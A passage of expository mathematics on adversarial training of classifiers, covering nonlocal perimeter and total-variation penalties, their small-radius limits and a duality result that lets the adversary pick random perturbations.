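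*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves a limit of this kind in general. If the class densities are continuous, the penalty approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data, as the radius shrinks to zero. Under a further condition, adversarial training in this limit selects a classifier with the shortest weighted boundary among those with the lowest ordinary error. This resembles the linear case, where a small radius selects the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly.

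The boundary penalty depends on where the classifier changes its decision, whereas an operator norm depends on how fast its scores change. Multiplying all the scores by 10 also multiplies the Jacobian's operator norm by 10 but doesn't move the boundary. A network can also be very steep in the empty space between classes without lengthening the boundary. The weight of the boundary penalty is exactly the radius, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

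The formula holds for any set $A$, including the one that a two-class network assigns to class 1. Its drawback is computational, because evaluating the penalty on a training example requires searching for the boundary within $\varepsilon$ of that example, as an attack does.

For unrestricted classifiers, the problem has an equivalent convex version. Bungert and colleagues replace the set by a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1 and minimize the average of $|u(x)-y|$ plus $\varepsilon\,\text{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$. The second term, a nonlocal total variation, is the average amount by which an attack within the radius can raise $u$ on examples of class 0 or lower it on examples of class 1. Thresholding a solution $u$ at almost every value between 0 and 1 gives an optimal classifier.

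For a smooth $u$ and a small radius, the largest such change is about $\varepsilon\|\nabla u(x)\|_*$, so the exact penalty becomes an input-gradient penalty. However, the problem is not convex in a network's weights, so the guarantee does not carry over to network training.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, address a difficulty in solving the convex problem. The maximum over attacks makes the objective non-smooth, and differentiating through a single worst attack is justified only if that attack is unique. They let the adversary move each input to a random point within the radius instead of a fixed one. This does not make the adversary stronger, but it turns the total variation into a maximum of expressions that are linear in $u$:

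$$\varepsilon\,\text{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max\ \mathbb E\big[u(x')-u(x)\ \text{for class 0},\ \ u(x)-u(x')\ \text{for class 1}\big],$$

where the maximum is over the rules for choosing the random point $x'$.

For continuous functions that vanish at infinity, some rule always attains the maximum, and each such rule gives a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at a kink. For functions that are only bounded, usually no rule attains the maximum, and subgradients arise only as limits. In image denoising, a similar formula for the ordinary total variation led to algorithms with proven convergence. Bungert and Schmitt present their result as a first step towards treating adversarial training with the same rigour.
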